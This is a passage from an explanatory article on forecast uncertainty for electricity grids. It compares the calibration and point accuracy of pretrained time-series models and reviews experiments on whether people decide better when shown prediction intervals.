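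| Part of the day | ±360 MW all day | Band that covers 90% in each part |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 720 | 413 |
| Moderate | 834 | 825 |
| Volatile | 1,393 | 1,238 |
| Whole day | 983 | 825 |

Both columns use the same point forecast, which has a mean absolute error of 160 MW, and both bands cover about 90% of outcomes over the day. Varying the width still improves the average score by 16%.

The opening section also gave margins of 204, 333 and 420 MW, which are narrower on average than the band with 90% coverage in every part. They cover 90% of outcomes over the whole day but only 84% in the volatile part. Their average interval score is 848 MW, worse than that band's 825 MW. A forecaster who minimizes the interval score therefore has no reason to accept lower coverage in the volatile hours, and here the better bounds do not reduce point accuracy.

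### How a good score can hide poor coverage

A forecaster can also lower the interval score by improving the point forecast, since smaller errors allow narrower intervals. This makes the score a poor test of calibration when two models differ in accuracy. Suppose one model's errors have a standard deviation of 300 MW and its 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes. Another model's errors are 7% smaller, with a standard deviation of 278 MW, but its 90% intervals miss 20% of outcomes, twice as many as an operator would expect. Both models have an expected interval score of about 1,240 MW.

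Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a real case in blood glucose readings. They compared five pretrained forecasting models with N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset, and ARIMA, the classical linear model. ARIMA had the lowest quantile loss, 56.3, just below the pretrained model TiRex at 56.6.

Calibration error, which measures calibration alone, is the gap between a quantile level and the share of outcomes that fall below the predicted quantile. If 16% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, the error at that level is 6 percentage points. Averaged over the nine levels from 10% to 90%, the error was 14.1 points for ARIMA and 3.1 for TiRex. ARIMA's intervals were far too wide, which ranking the models by quantile loss would not have shown.

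Calibration error can also mislead. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of solar output at night, which is always zero. A perfect forecast sets every quantile to zero, so every outcome counts as at or below every quantile. This gives an average calibration error of 50 points, the worst possible. Forecasters who use this measure for solar power should exclude nighttime hours.

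### How fitting the bounds can damage the point forecast

Training a neural network to predict a mean μ and a variance σ² together can reduce point accuracy. The maximum likelihood loss given earlier has a slope of (μ − y)/σ² with respect to the mean, so an error has less influence on the mean in hours when the predicted variance is large. If the predicted σ is 200 MW under a clear sky and 800 MW under an overcast one, the same error has one-sixteenth as much influence when it is overcast.

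Giving overcast errors less weight is right if they are unavoidable, because noisy hours provide less information about the mean. It does harm if the errors are large only because the network has not yet learned the pattern. Suppose the forecast for overcast days is 600 MW too high, which the network could learn to correct, and random variation adds a standard deviation of 200 MW. The predicted variance grows to account for both, reaching 600² + 200² = 400,000 MW². On clear days, which have only the random variation, it is 40,000 MW². Overcast errors therefore get a tenth of the weight of clear-day errors, so the network is slow to correct the 600 MW mistake. Training may end with a poor forecast and bounds wide enough to cover its errors.

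Seitzer and colleagues described this failure in 2022. Their remedy multiplies each hour's loss by the predicted variance raised to a power β, and treats that multiplier as a constant when calculating slopes. Setting β to 0 leaves the loss unchanged, while setting it to 1 trains the mean as squared error would. They recommended 0.5, which gives the overcast errors in the first example a quarter of the weight of the clear-sky ones instead of a sixteenth.

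In 2023, Stirn and colleagues proposed a stricter separation between training the mean and training the variance. Their method trains the mean output as if with squared error and prevents the variance output from altering the layers the two share. The point forecast should then be as accurate as that of a network with no variance output.

In quantile regression, a model can't reduce the penalty for a bad forecast by predicting a larger variance. But a network that outputs many quantiles is trained to minimize their total loss, so a small network may lose some accuracy at the median to fit the outer quantiles. The MISO model's forecast and bounds were fitted together despite this possible loss.

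Adler and colleagues tested how much the form of the output matters. They kept the five pretrained networks fixed and trained new output layers to predict quantiles, a normal distribution, a Student's t distribution or a mixture of distributions. Point accuracy was very similar for all four. Calibration was similar too, except for the normal distribution, whose intervals were consistently too wide. The normal version was also slightly less accurate in some cases, so its worse calibration brought no gain in accuracy. Because the networks were fixed, the test couldn't show whether training the networks themselves to predict bounds would reduce their point accuracy.

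### Correcting the bounds afterwards

A forecaster can improve calibration without losing point accuracy by finishing the point forecast first. Conformal methods then set or move only the bounds, so the mean absolute error stays the same. The one possible drawback is that the forecaster can't train the model on the data held back for measuring errors. That matters little with a long history, and not at all for a pretrained model that the forecaster never refits.

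If the point forecast is the model's 50% quantile, correcting all the quantiles can change it. Suppose 58% of outcomes fall below that quantile. The correction relabels it as the 58% quantile and uses a lower value as the new median. This usually improves point accuracy, because the value that minimizes mean absolute error has half of the outcomes on each side. A forecaster who prefers the old value can keep it as the point forecast.

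*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests such relabelling on 14 pretrained models. For most datasets, the researchers used the earliest 20% of the forecasts to learn the true level of each quantile and checked the new labels on the rest. The calibration error fell by 37% when they pooled all lead times, but by only 19% when they calculated it separately for each lead time and averaged the results. In one daily dataset of Seattle traffic, relabelling raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

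The improvement is smaller for separate lead times because one set of labels applies to every forecast, so relabelling can't widen the intervals at one hour and narrow them at another. In an hourly version of the Seattle data, another model had coverage errors of up to 38 percentage points at particular times of day. These almost cancelled, leaving a pooled error of 0.8 points. Relabelling slightly increased the average error at each lead time, from 10.5 to 11.7 points. That model's bounds need a separate correction for each hour, which still wouldn't change the point forecast.

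### Are the most accurate models the best calibrated?

Adler and colleagues' datasets cover online reviews, shop sales, glucose, heart rates, crime reports and patent filings. On all of them except shop sales and crime reports, the most accurate of the five pretrained models also had the lowest calibration error or tied for it. For crime reports, YingLong was the least accurate of the five models and the best calibrated, but its point error was only 3% above the lowest.

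Within each dataset, a series' point error was not correlated with its calibration error. Across datasets, the correlation was 0.90, but this depends almost entirely on the patent filings, where the pretrained models had very large point errors and calibration errors of 15 to 26 points. For the other five datasets, the correlation between the models' average point and calibration errors is only about 0.2, so the 0.90 is weak evidence that series that are hard to forecast are also hard to put bounds around.

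Except on patents, the pretrained models had calibration errors of 1 to 8 points, compared with 6 to 12 for N-BEATS and 13 to 20 for ARIMA. The results are less encouraging in the later study, which covers 14 models and 55 forecasting tasks from the GIFT-Eval benchmark. The models' average calibration errors range from about 5 to 15 points. Sundial, which generates sample paths, was the worst, and its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes.

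Ansari and colleagues report point accuracy on the same benchmark for several of these models. Their score is the average reduction in point error relative to a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. In the table, Chronos-Bolt preceded Chronos-2, TabPFN-TS adapts a model designed for tabular data, and Moirai comes from Salesforce. Ranges cover different sizes of the same model.

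| Model | Reduction in point error | Calibration error, lead times pooled (points) | Calibration error, average over lead times (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 30.2% | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 29.5% | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| TiRex | 27.6% | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 19.2% | 5.1–5.2 | 8.0–8.3 |
| TabPFN-TS | 16.6% | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Moirai 1.1 | 9.9% | 4.8–5.4 | 7.8–8.6 |

The evidence for a trade-off between calibration and point accuracy is weak, and TiRex does well on both. The two most accurate models do have the largest calibration errors, but the pooled calibration errors differ by less than 3 points, and each has a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 1 point. The accuracy scores also cover all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, while the calibration errors cover only the 55 with short horizons.

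Across individual models and datasets, the study of 14 models found that better calibration tended to go with higher accuracy. But it measured accuracy with CRPS, which itself improves with calibration, so part of that relationship comes from the metric.

A forecaster choosing among these models would probably do better to compare accuracy first, because poor calibration is easier to repair. Relabelling reduced the pooled calibration error by 40% for Chronos-2 and 51% for TimesFM 2.5, compared with 16% for TiRex. No equally simple fix would make Moirai's point forecasts as accurate as Chronos-2's.

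These calibration errors are averages over levels from 10% to 90%, but grid operators mostly need higher levels. Ansari and colleagues tested 90%, 95% and 98% intervals on three benchmarks, scoring them by weighted interval score and by the gap between actual and nominal coverage. Chronos-2 came first in 23 of 24 comparisons, which included only models that can output such extreme quantiles.

The study of 14 models reports errors at these levels for four of them. At the 95% quantile, the average error was 2.9 percentage points for Chronos-2, 2.7 for a mid-sized Moirai model, and 18.3 for Sundial. With an error of 2.9 points, an operator who expects net load to exceed the upper bound in 5% of hours might find that it does so in about 8%, or in about 2%.

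### A better point forecast with worse bounds

Some changes to a forecasting system do improve the point forecast at the expense of the bounds. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, found one when they forecast the output of wind turbines from wind speed. They compared three ways of using the same five pretrained models:

- **Direct:** the model forecasts wind speed and output together from their histories.
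- **Single path:** the model forecasts wind speed first. The software then supplies the median of that forecast as if it were known, and the model forecasts output again.
- **Sampled paths:** the software draws 100 possible wind speed paths from the forecast, the model forecasts output for each, and the software pools the results.

Using a single path reduced the mean absolute error for every model compared with the direct method. The effect on the coverage of the 80% intervals was severe:

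| Model | Direct | Single path | Sampled paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 71.9% | 46.1% | 65.2% |
| TimesFM-3 | 71.8% | 25.5% | 72.5% |
| TiRex-2 | 84.1% | 30.5% | 79.8% |
| t0 | 79.9% | 30.2% | 68.5% |
| CITRAS-FM | 53.0% | 34.4% | 43.5% |

Coverage falls because the interval no longer includes the uncertainty about wind speed. Suppose the output error would have a standard deviation of 100 MW if the wind speed were known, and the wind forecast adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 200 MW. The total error then has a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or 224 MW. An 80% interval based on the 100 MW alone extends 128 MW either side of the forecast and covers only 43% of outcomes.

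Sampled paths restored most of the lost coverage for four of the five models. They also gave slightly lower quantile loss than the direct method for every model except Chronos-2. A forecaster can therefore use the predicted wind speed and still account for most of its uncertainty, but this requires running the model 100 times.

The same shortcut is tempting in load forecasting. When Choi and colleagues forecast electricity load from air temperature, coverage fell from about 70% to between 46% and 61% for four of the models when they used a single predicted temperature path. Archived weather forecasts help avoid this problem.

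Long forecasts can have a similar problem. Chronos-Bolt forecasts 64 steps at a time, which is 16 hours of quarter-hourly data. To forecast further ahead, the software adds the median forecast to the history, as if those values had already occurred, and runs the model again. Adler and colleagues tested two alternatives on forecasts of 256 steps. One extends the history separately with each predicted quantile, and the other follows 100 randomly sampled paths. Sampled paths gave better calibration, but the intervals were still too narrow. TiRex and YingLong, which don't need to reuse their own forecasts, were generally better calibrated.

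### Two versions of an Indian price forecast

*Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pratap, 2026) compares two forecasting systems with nearly identical point accuracy. Both predict quarter-hourly prices for renewable electricity traded a day ahead on the Indian Energy Exchange. The test covers 24,672 prices over 257 days, from January 1 to September 14, 2026.

Both systems add up the outputs of many small decision trees, with separate trees for the point forecast and for each of nine quantiles. Version 1 uses past prices and the calendar. Version 2 adds past auction volumes and price trends, and gives recent days more weight. In version 1, a daily correction moves each quantile according to its errors over the previous 30 days but does not change the point forecast. Pratap also ran Chronos-2 on the price history alone.

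| System | Mean absolute error (rupees/MWh) | Coverage of 80% intervals | Average width (rupees/MWh) | Average pinball loss (rupees/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 397.9 | 81.2% | 1,395 | 171.6 |
| Version 2 | 395.5 | 83.2% | 3,566 | 192.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 583.3 | 78.3% | 1,596 | 234.2 |

The two versions' point errors differ by less than 1%, well within the uncertainty of the comparison, and both have coverage a little above 80%. But version 2's intervals are 2.56 times as wide and its pinball loss is 12% higher, so point error and coverage alone don't show which version is better. Chronos-2's coverage is almost as close to 80% as version 1's, even though its point errors are 47% larger.

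A price ceiling complicates the coverage figures. No price in the test was above 10,000 rupees, and 26% were at or very near that level. The software caps the upper bound at 10,000, and Pratap counts a price equal to the bound as covered. If version 1's intervals contained all the prices at or very near the ceiling, they would have covered only about 75% of the rest.

Version 1's bounds covered 64% of the 464 prices below 1,000 rupees. Pratap presents this as a failure hidden by the average. It may be, but even correct bounds could have low coverage in this group, because it is defined by the actual price rather than the forecast price.

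Pratap later tried using the quantiles to improve the point forecast. From 9 a.m. to mid-afternoon, one new version forecast a weighted average of two quantiles, with 85% of the weight on the 10% quantile and 15% on the 20% quantile. If those quantiles were right, the actual price would be above this forecast more than 80% of the time, and the median would have a smaller mean absolute error. Over four days in late October, this version had a mean absolute error of 789 rupees, compared with 828 for a version that didn't build its forecast from quantiles. Over 21 days, its error was higher, at 824 rupees compared with 716 for the other version.

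The two versions also differed in their training, so the quantile formula may not explain the whole gap. But if the 10% quantile is the best point forecast at midday, the model's quantiles are too high then. Correcting them would improve the bounds and give the forecaster a better median to use as the point forecast.

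## Do people decide better when they see the bounds?

One argument for showing a single number is that an operator with several alarms and ten minutes left has to enter one figure for reserve, and a range doesn't settle which one. Operators may also take a wide range to mean that the forecaster doesn't know, and discount it in the hours when it matters. Bounds may add little for someone who has worked evening shifts for ten years and already knows that sunset is risky and 4 a.m. isn't. *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty* (Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues, 2022) reports that current energy management systems can't work with probabilistic forecasts at all.

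When the costs are known and the decision repeats every day, a person may have little to add. *Decision-making in energy markets under uncertainty* (Bessa, 2022) gives an example from four wind turbines in France. Software that always bid the quantile implied by the penalties for delivering too much or too little earned 93% of what it would have earned with perfect foresight.

The argument for showing bounds is that a single number doesn't show the risk the decision depends on. Suppose that on two evenings the net load forecast is 26,000 MW and the grid has 27,000 MW available. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 300 MW on the first evening and 800 MW on the second, the chance of a shortage rises from 0.04% to 11%. An operator with only the point forecast sees 1,000 MW of spare capacity both times, and somebody else has already decided, perhaps unintentionally, how much risk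 is acceptable.

### Salting roads for money

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) paid 51 students at Pennsylvania State University to run an imaginary road-salting company. Each night, students saw a forecast of the minimum temperature and decided whether to spend 1,000 tokens on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, the penalty ranged from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday. They played three games of 30 nights, starting each with 30,000 tokens, and received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left at the end of one game chosen at random.

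Everyone saw the same forecasts and the same outcomes, but not the same information about errors:

- 17 students learned only that the error averaged about 2°F, and that the temperature had a two-thirds chance of being within that distance of the forecast.
- 19 students saw a separate error for each night, with the same two-thirds chance.
- 15 students saw each night's error and the probability of freezing.

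The 17 students in effect had a band of constant width, while the others had one that changed every night, so the experiment is an unusually direct test of showing a changing width. The width can change which decision is right. Suppose Wednesday's forecast is 35°F, three degrees above freezing. With an error of 1°F, the chance of freezing is 0.1% and the expected penalty is about 13 tokens, so salting would waste money. With an error of 4°F, the chance is 23% and the expected penalty is about 2,270 tokens, more than twice the cost of salting. A student who assumes the usual 2°F would calculate an expected penalty of about 670 tokens and leave the road unsalted in both cases.

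Roulston and colleagues scored each decision by its expected profit, using the true probability of freezing. These are the averages per game:

| Information about errors | Expected profit (tokens) | Variance of profit (millions) | Actual profit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error only | 14,180 | 46.4 | 14,530 |
| Each night's error | 15,590 | 32.0 | 14,530 |
| Each night's error and the probability of freezing | 15,840 | 33.8 | 14,690 |

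Showing students the error for each night's forecast raised their expected profit by 10% and cut its variance by 31%. Adding the probability of freezing made no statistically significant difference, so the students apparently got most of the information they needed from the forecast and its error.

Actual profits were almost identical. The result of a game depends on a few freezing nights, and because every student faced the same 90 nights, adding more students wouldn't have averaged out the luck. A manager who compared only the final balances would have concluded that the nightly errors were useless. A control room that tries out bounds for a season and judges them by the bill could easily make the same mistake.

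The improvement in expected profit was clearest in the first game and not quite significant in the third (p = 0.076). This is partly because the width of the bounds seldom changes the best decision. A perfect player and one who salts whenever the forecast is within 2°F of freezing would have made different decisions on only 6 nights in the first game, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Likewise, bounds can help a grid operator only in hours when spare capacity is small enough for the size of the forecast error to matter.

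Later experiments on weather decisions mostly agree. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn reported in 2009 that people decided better with uncertainty estimates than without them. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, summarizes a series of studies in which the benefit didn't depend on higher education. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, participants' decisions improved but still fell short of the economic ideal.

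### A flood game for forecasters

Students playing for a few dollars are in a very different position from control room operators. *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) describes a game played by a more expert group, the audience at a conference session on flood and weather forecasting. Most of the 98 players were researchers or professionals in hydrological forecasting and related fields.

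Each player had to decide whether to open a gate that would divert a river onto farmland. Opening it cost 2,000 tokens of play money. Leaving it shut cost 7,000 if the river rose above 3.9 m and flooded the town. By the cost rule, a player should open the gate when the chance of a flood exceeds 2,000/7,000, or 29%.

The players first made six decisions with a forecast level, its error and the probability of a flood. They then faced the same six forecasts in a different order, and for four of them saw only the forecast level:

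| Forecast and error | Chance of a flood | Opened the gate with full information | Opened the gate with the forecast only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 ± 0.07 m | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| 3.71 ± 0.16 m | 13% | 7% | 62% |
| 3.58 ± 0.37 m | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 3.52 ± 0.51 m | 24% | 45% | 10% |

All four chances are below 29%, so the gate should have stayed shut every time. Players who saw only the forecast opened it most often when the level was closest to 3.9 m, the reverse of the order of risk. When players also saw the error and the probability, they got the order right. Based on the stated probabilities, the average player lost about 460 tokens to unnecessary openings in these four rounds with full information, and 1,900 with only the forecast.

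Ramos and colleagues judge the decisions in hindsight, which makes the players look worse than they were. When the forecast was 3.89 m with a 48% chance of a flood, 79% of players opened the gate. Ramos and colleagues don't count this as the optimal decision because the river stayed below the limit. But by the cost rule, opening the gate was right at 48%, and most players decided correctly in all six rounds with full information.

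Over each full game, 72 of the 98 players lost more when they had less information, 14 lost less and 12 lost the same. The average difference was 3,000 tokens, a tenth of the starting stake. The order of play probably exaggerates this difference. Everyone played with full information first, and the second game then opened with a flood when 86 players had left the gate shut. In the next round, 72 of those 86 opened it. Some of that caution was surely a reaction to the flood, but the next forecast was also higher, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

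The game partly answers the objection about pressure. The players had 15 minutes to learn the rules and make 12 decisions, and most of them still used the uncertainty sensibly. However, they were not accountable for any real flooding.

### Selling wind power before a storm

A game about an offshore wind farm comes closer to running a grid. Turbines shut down to prevent damage when the wind reaches about 25 m/s, so a storm can cut a farm's output from full to zero. Players had to decide a day ahead whether to sell all of the farm's output or half of it. Selling everything earned €5,000 if the turbines kept running and lost €5,000 if they shut down. Selling half earned €2,500 if they kept running and nothing if they shut down. Selling half earns more on average when the chance of a shutdown is above one third.

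For each situation, players first decided from three point forecasts of power and one of wind speed. They then saw nine quantiles of each, taken from 75 weather simulations, and could change their decision. The game's designers give the number of situations as 12 in talks, but Möhrlen and colleagues report 20.

Players did modestly better when they saw the quantiles. *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative* (Möhrlen and Fleischhut, 2020) reported slightly higher income, more correct decisions and fewer risky ones among 120 players, who changed their minds in 18% of cases. The best balance was €27,500 with the quantiles and €25,000 without them. Selling everything instead of half on one day without a shutdown would account for that difference. In a later analysis of 105 players, Möhrlen (2021) found that 70% did as well or better with the quantiles and the other 30% did worse.

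The quantiles helped much more in some situations than in others. According to Bessa, 48% of players changed their decision in one of the 12 situations, but no more than 10% did in three others. Möhrlen and colleagues describe another case in which the charts showed little uncertainty, so players expected no shutdown and wrongly took the risk. A narrow band encourages people to take risks, which is dangerous if the band understates the uncertainty.

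It isn't clear how many players were professionals. Bessa describes the 105 as coming from the energy industry, whereas Möhrlen and Fleischhut say the public game stored no information about its players. A larger weakness is that everyone saw the point forecasts first, so the improvement may come partly from having a second look at the same situation. People also tend to stick with a decision they've made, which would hide some of the benefit. Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Giebel (2022), in *Behavioural decision-making Experiments in weather-driven Energy Systems*, present a follow-up that avoids both problems. Players make 20 decisions with each kind of forecast in separate blocks, in random order, and rate their confidence each time.

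In both games, people agreed more when they saw the uncertainty. The flood players produced 14 different sequences of decisions with full information and 20 with less. In the wind game, the middle half of the final balances spanned a range a third narrower when players saw the quantiles. Supporters of a fixed rule complain that the amount of reserve otherwise depends on who is on shift. Good bounds might reduce that variation without a rule, though they wouldn't remove it.

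### When intervals didn't help

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from factory planning. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked people to set next week's production from a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. Either producing too little cost twice as much per unit as producing too much, or the reverse. The intervals didn't improve the decisions, and they made people less likely to adjust properly for the unequal costs.

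The cost rule suggests why. If a missing unit costs twice as much as a surplus one, the best production level is the 67% quantile of demand. The 50% interval ends at the 75% quantile and the 95% interval at the 97.5% quantile, so both upper bounds are too high. With normally distributed demand, the planner should go 64% of the way from the forecast to the upper bound of the 50% interval, or 22% of the way to the upper bound of the 95% interval. Few people could work that out by looking at a chart. Goodwin and colleagues found that a simple rule of thumb, applied to an 85% interval, would have led to nearly optimal decisions.

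This matters for grids because reserve is an amount. In the road, flood and wind games, people chose between two actions, and a rough sense of the risk is often enough for that. An operator deciding whether to hold 1,400 or 1,700 MW of reserve is in the planner's position. One remedy is to draw the upper bound at the level that the costs imply, so that it equals the amount of reserve to hold. The operator then mostly copies the number, which is close to what supporters of a rule wanted. Judgement is still needed on exceptional days, when the operator has information that the model doesn't use.

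More detailed descriptions of the future can also make decisions worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found that production decisions were further from the optimum when people received scenarios as well as past demand. Scenarios aren't intervals, so this is only indirect evidence against showing bounds.

### Four ways to draw the same forecast

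The display affects what people can work out from a forecast. For example, an evening forecast might be 26,000 MW, with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 600 MW, on a grid with 27,000 MW available.

- **A shaded band** for the 90% interval runs from about 25,010 to 26,990 MW. The operator can see that 27,000 MW is just outside the band but not how likely net load is to reach it, unless the operator remembers that 5% of outcomes lie above the upper bound.
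- **A fan** draws several intervals inside one another, as the wind game did with its nine quantiles. The operator can estimate the chance of exceeding any limit by finding the nearest quantile.
- **A threshold probability** states the answer directly: a 5% chance of exceeding 27,000 MW.
- **A quantile dotplot** draws 20 dots along the megawatt scale, each representing a 5% chance. One dot is above 27,000 MW.

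The threshold probability is the quickest to use, but it applies to only one limit. If a power station fails and leaves 26,500 MW, the 5% figure no longer applies, but the operator can count four dots above the new limit and read a 20% chance. Roulston and colleagues similarly note that a forecaster can give everyone the same standard error, but the probability that matters depends on each user's decision.

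In a 2016 study of bus arrival times by Kay and colleagues, people's probability estimates varied less with quantile dotplots than with a smooth curve. In a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people decided when to leave for a bus and were paid according to their choices. Those who saw plots with 50 dots achieved 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than those who saw no uncertainty. People who saw written intervals did less well, and their results depended on which probability level the researchers chose for the interval, much as one would expect from the factory experiment.

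A dotplot covers one hour, so a full day would need 24 of them. A band or fan fits the whole day into one chart and makes it easy to see when the uncertainty grows. A control room could use the band for the day and open a dotplot for a particular hour. This combination is worth testing, but nobody in these experiments used it, so we don't yet know whether it improves decisions.

### What people think a band means

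Savelli and Joslyn (2013) report three experiments with temperature forecasts in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*. People who saw intervals were better at recognizing unreliable forecasts, expected a narrower range of outcomes and were more decisive than people who saw a single value. People who see no range seem to imagine their own, which is often too wide, rather than assume the forecast is certain.

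However, some people who saw the interval as a graphic mistook its ends for definite forecasts of the day's high and low temperatures. The same mistake is easy to make with net load, which also rises and falls during the day. An operator could read the bounds for hour 21 as the lowest and highest load expected within that hour, and conclude that load will certainly reach the upper bound. A label such as "1 evening in 20 will be above this line" is harder to misread in this way.

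A shaded band with a sharp edge also encourages people to treat the edge as a limit. A uniform colour suggests that every value inside is equally likely and that nothing outside can happen. For a normal distribution, a value at the centre of a 90% interval is about four times as likely as one at the edge, and a value just outside the edge is almost as likely as one just inside. Fading the colour would be more accurate, but then the operator can't read off an exact bound.

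An operator planning for a shortage needs only the upper bound, but seeing it alone may lead them to overestimate the load. In a 2011 study, Joslyn, Savelli and Nadav-Greenberg found that people who saw only the worst-case bound moved their own estimate of the outcome towards it. An operator who did this might buy the right reserve but schedule everything else for too much load. Displaying the point forecast prominently beside the bound may help.

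Bounds also leave out doubts the forecaster can't put into numbers. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from the kind an interval expresses. In a record heat wave, an operator needs both the interval and a plain warning that the model's training data includes no such day.

### After a miss or a false alarm

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) conclude from their experiments on advice that advisers may be more persuasive when they put confidence intervals around their estimates. This suggests that operators would not lose faith in a forecaster who regularly admits uncertainty. An interval also gives operators a fair way to judge the forecaster. Almost every point forecast is wrong by some amount, but operators can check whether outcomes fall outside the interval about as often as its nominal level implies.

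LeClerc and Joslyn varied how wrong the forecasts were in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (2011). People became reluctant to act when the errors grew, but less so if the forecasts came with uncertainty estimates, which also increased trust.

The same study also tested software that recommends a decision. People who received recommendations did no better than people with a point forecast alone, and adding recommendations to the uncertainty estimates did not improve decisions further. This matters when a rule calculates the reserve requirement but operators can override it, because operators who see only the recommended number may override it at the wrong times.

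False alarms are a particular problem when the event is rare. At a 5% threshold, up to 19 of every 20 warnings will be false even if the probabilities are exactly right, which is what the Australian companies objected to. LeClerc and Joslyn studied this "cry wolf" effect in 2015 and found that people trusted advice less after many false alarms. Reducing the number slightly made little difference, but adding a probability improved people's decisions. When no shortage follows, a warning with only the words "low reserve" looks like a failure, while a warning with a 6% chance of a shortage is consistent with that outcome.

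People who see the bounds still react to what happened last. *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast* (Arnal, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) found that the value players in a flood game placed on a forecast depended partly on how well they thought they had performed. An operator who has a bad night may therefore blame the bounds even if they were good. Reviewing a season of forecasts, including the quiet nights, would give a fairer picture than reviewing only the last miss.

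### Does it help if the width follows the clock?

People respond to changes in the width of the bounds. In the flood game, nearly twice as many players opened the gate when the forecast was 3.52 m with a wider error than when it was 3.58 m with a narrower one. In the road game, students who saw each night's error made better use of the same forecasts than students who saw an average error. Roulston and Kaplan (2009), in *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty*, gave students 50% and 90% intervals for temperatures over five days, with a small cash reward for picking the more likely of two outcomes. Those students chose better than students who saw only the expected temperature.

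None of these experiments tested bounds whose width rises and falls at the same hours every day. In the road game, the error on one night was unrelated to the error on the next, so the students given the average error had no pattern to learn. The experiments therefore don't test the sceptics' argument that an experienced operator may already have learned the daily pattern. That argument is plausible for sunset, which comes every day, but less so for an unusual combination of wind and cloud.

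The experiments also tested the bounds under favorable conditions. Roulston and colleagues drew each temperature from the distribution they had shown the students, so the stated errors were exactly right. Real bounds, including those from pretrained forecasting models, can be much too narrow at particular hours. Even if operators can use correct bounds, they might not notice when a band is too narrow, and might trust it and cut their reserve.

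A trial could settle most of this with working operators and archived days from their own grid, with the dates removed. Each operator would set the reserve for every hour of a simulated day, using one of three displays:

- a point forecast with a band of constant width
- a point forecast with a band whose width depends only on the hour
- a point forecast with a band whose width depends on the hour and the weather forecast

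The constant, hourly and weather-based bands would all have the same average coverage. If operators already know which hours are risky, they should decide no better with the hourly band than with the constant one. If they decide better with the weather-based band than with the hourly one, they have learned something from it that they didn't know from experience. The researchers should also test a fixed rule on the same days, because if operators do worse than the rule even with the best bounds, that is a reason to use the rule.

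The trial should score expected cost, as the road experiment did, so that a few lucky or unlucky days don't decide the result. It should also measure how much each operator changes the reserve when the interval widens. If a 95% upper bound minimizes expected cost and the errors are symmetrical, the right reserve is half the width of the 90% interval, so operators should add 50 MW for every 100 MW of extra width. An operator who adds only 20 MW has noticed the wider band but hasn't responded enough. On some days, the trial should show a band that is too narrow, to measure how much harm a misleading display does.

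A trial comparing displays would need a manageable number of operators. In the game with the weakest effect, seeing each night's error improved the students' expected profit by about half a standard deviation. With a separate group for each display, a trial would need about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size between two displays. Many control rooms employ fewer people than that. About 20 operators would be enough if each used all the displays on different days and their scores on any two displays had a correlation of 0.7.
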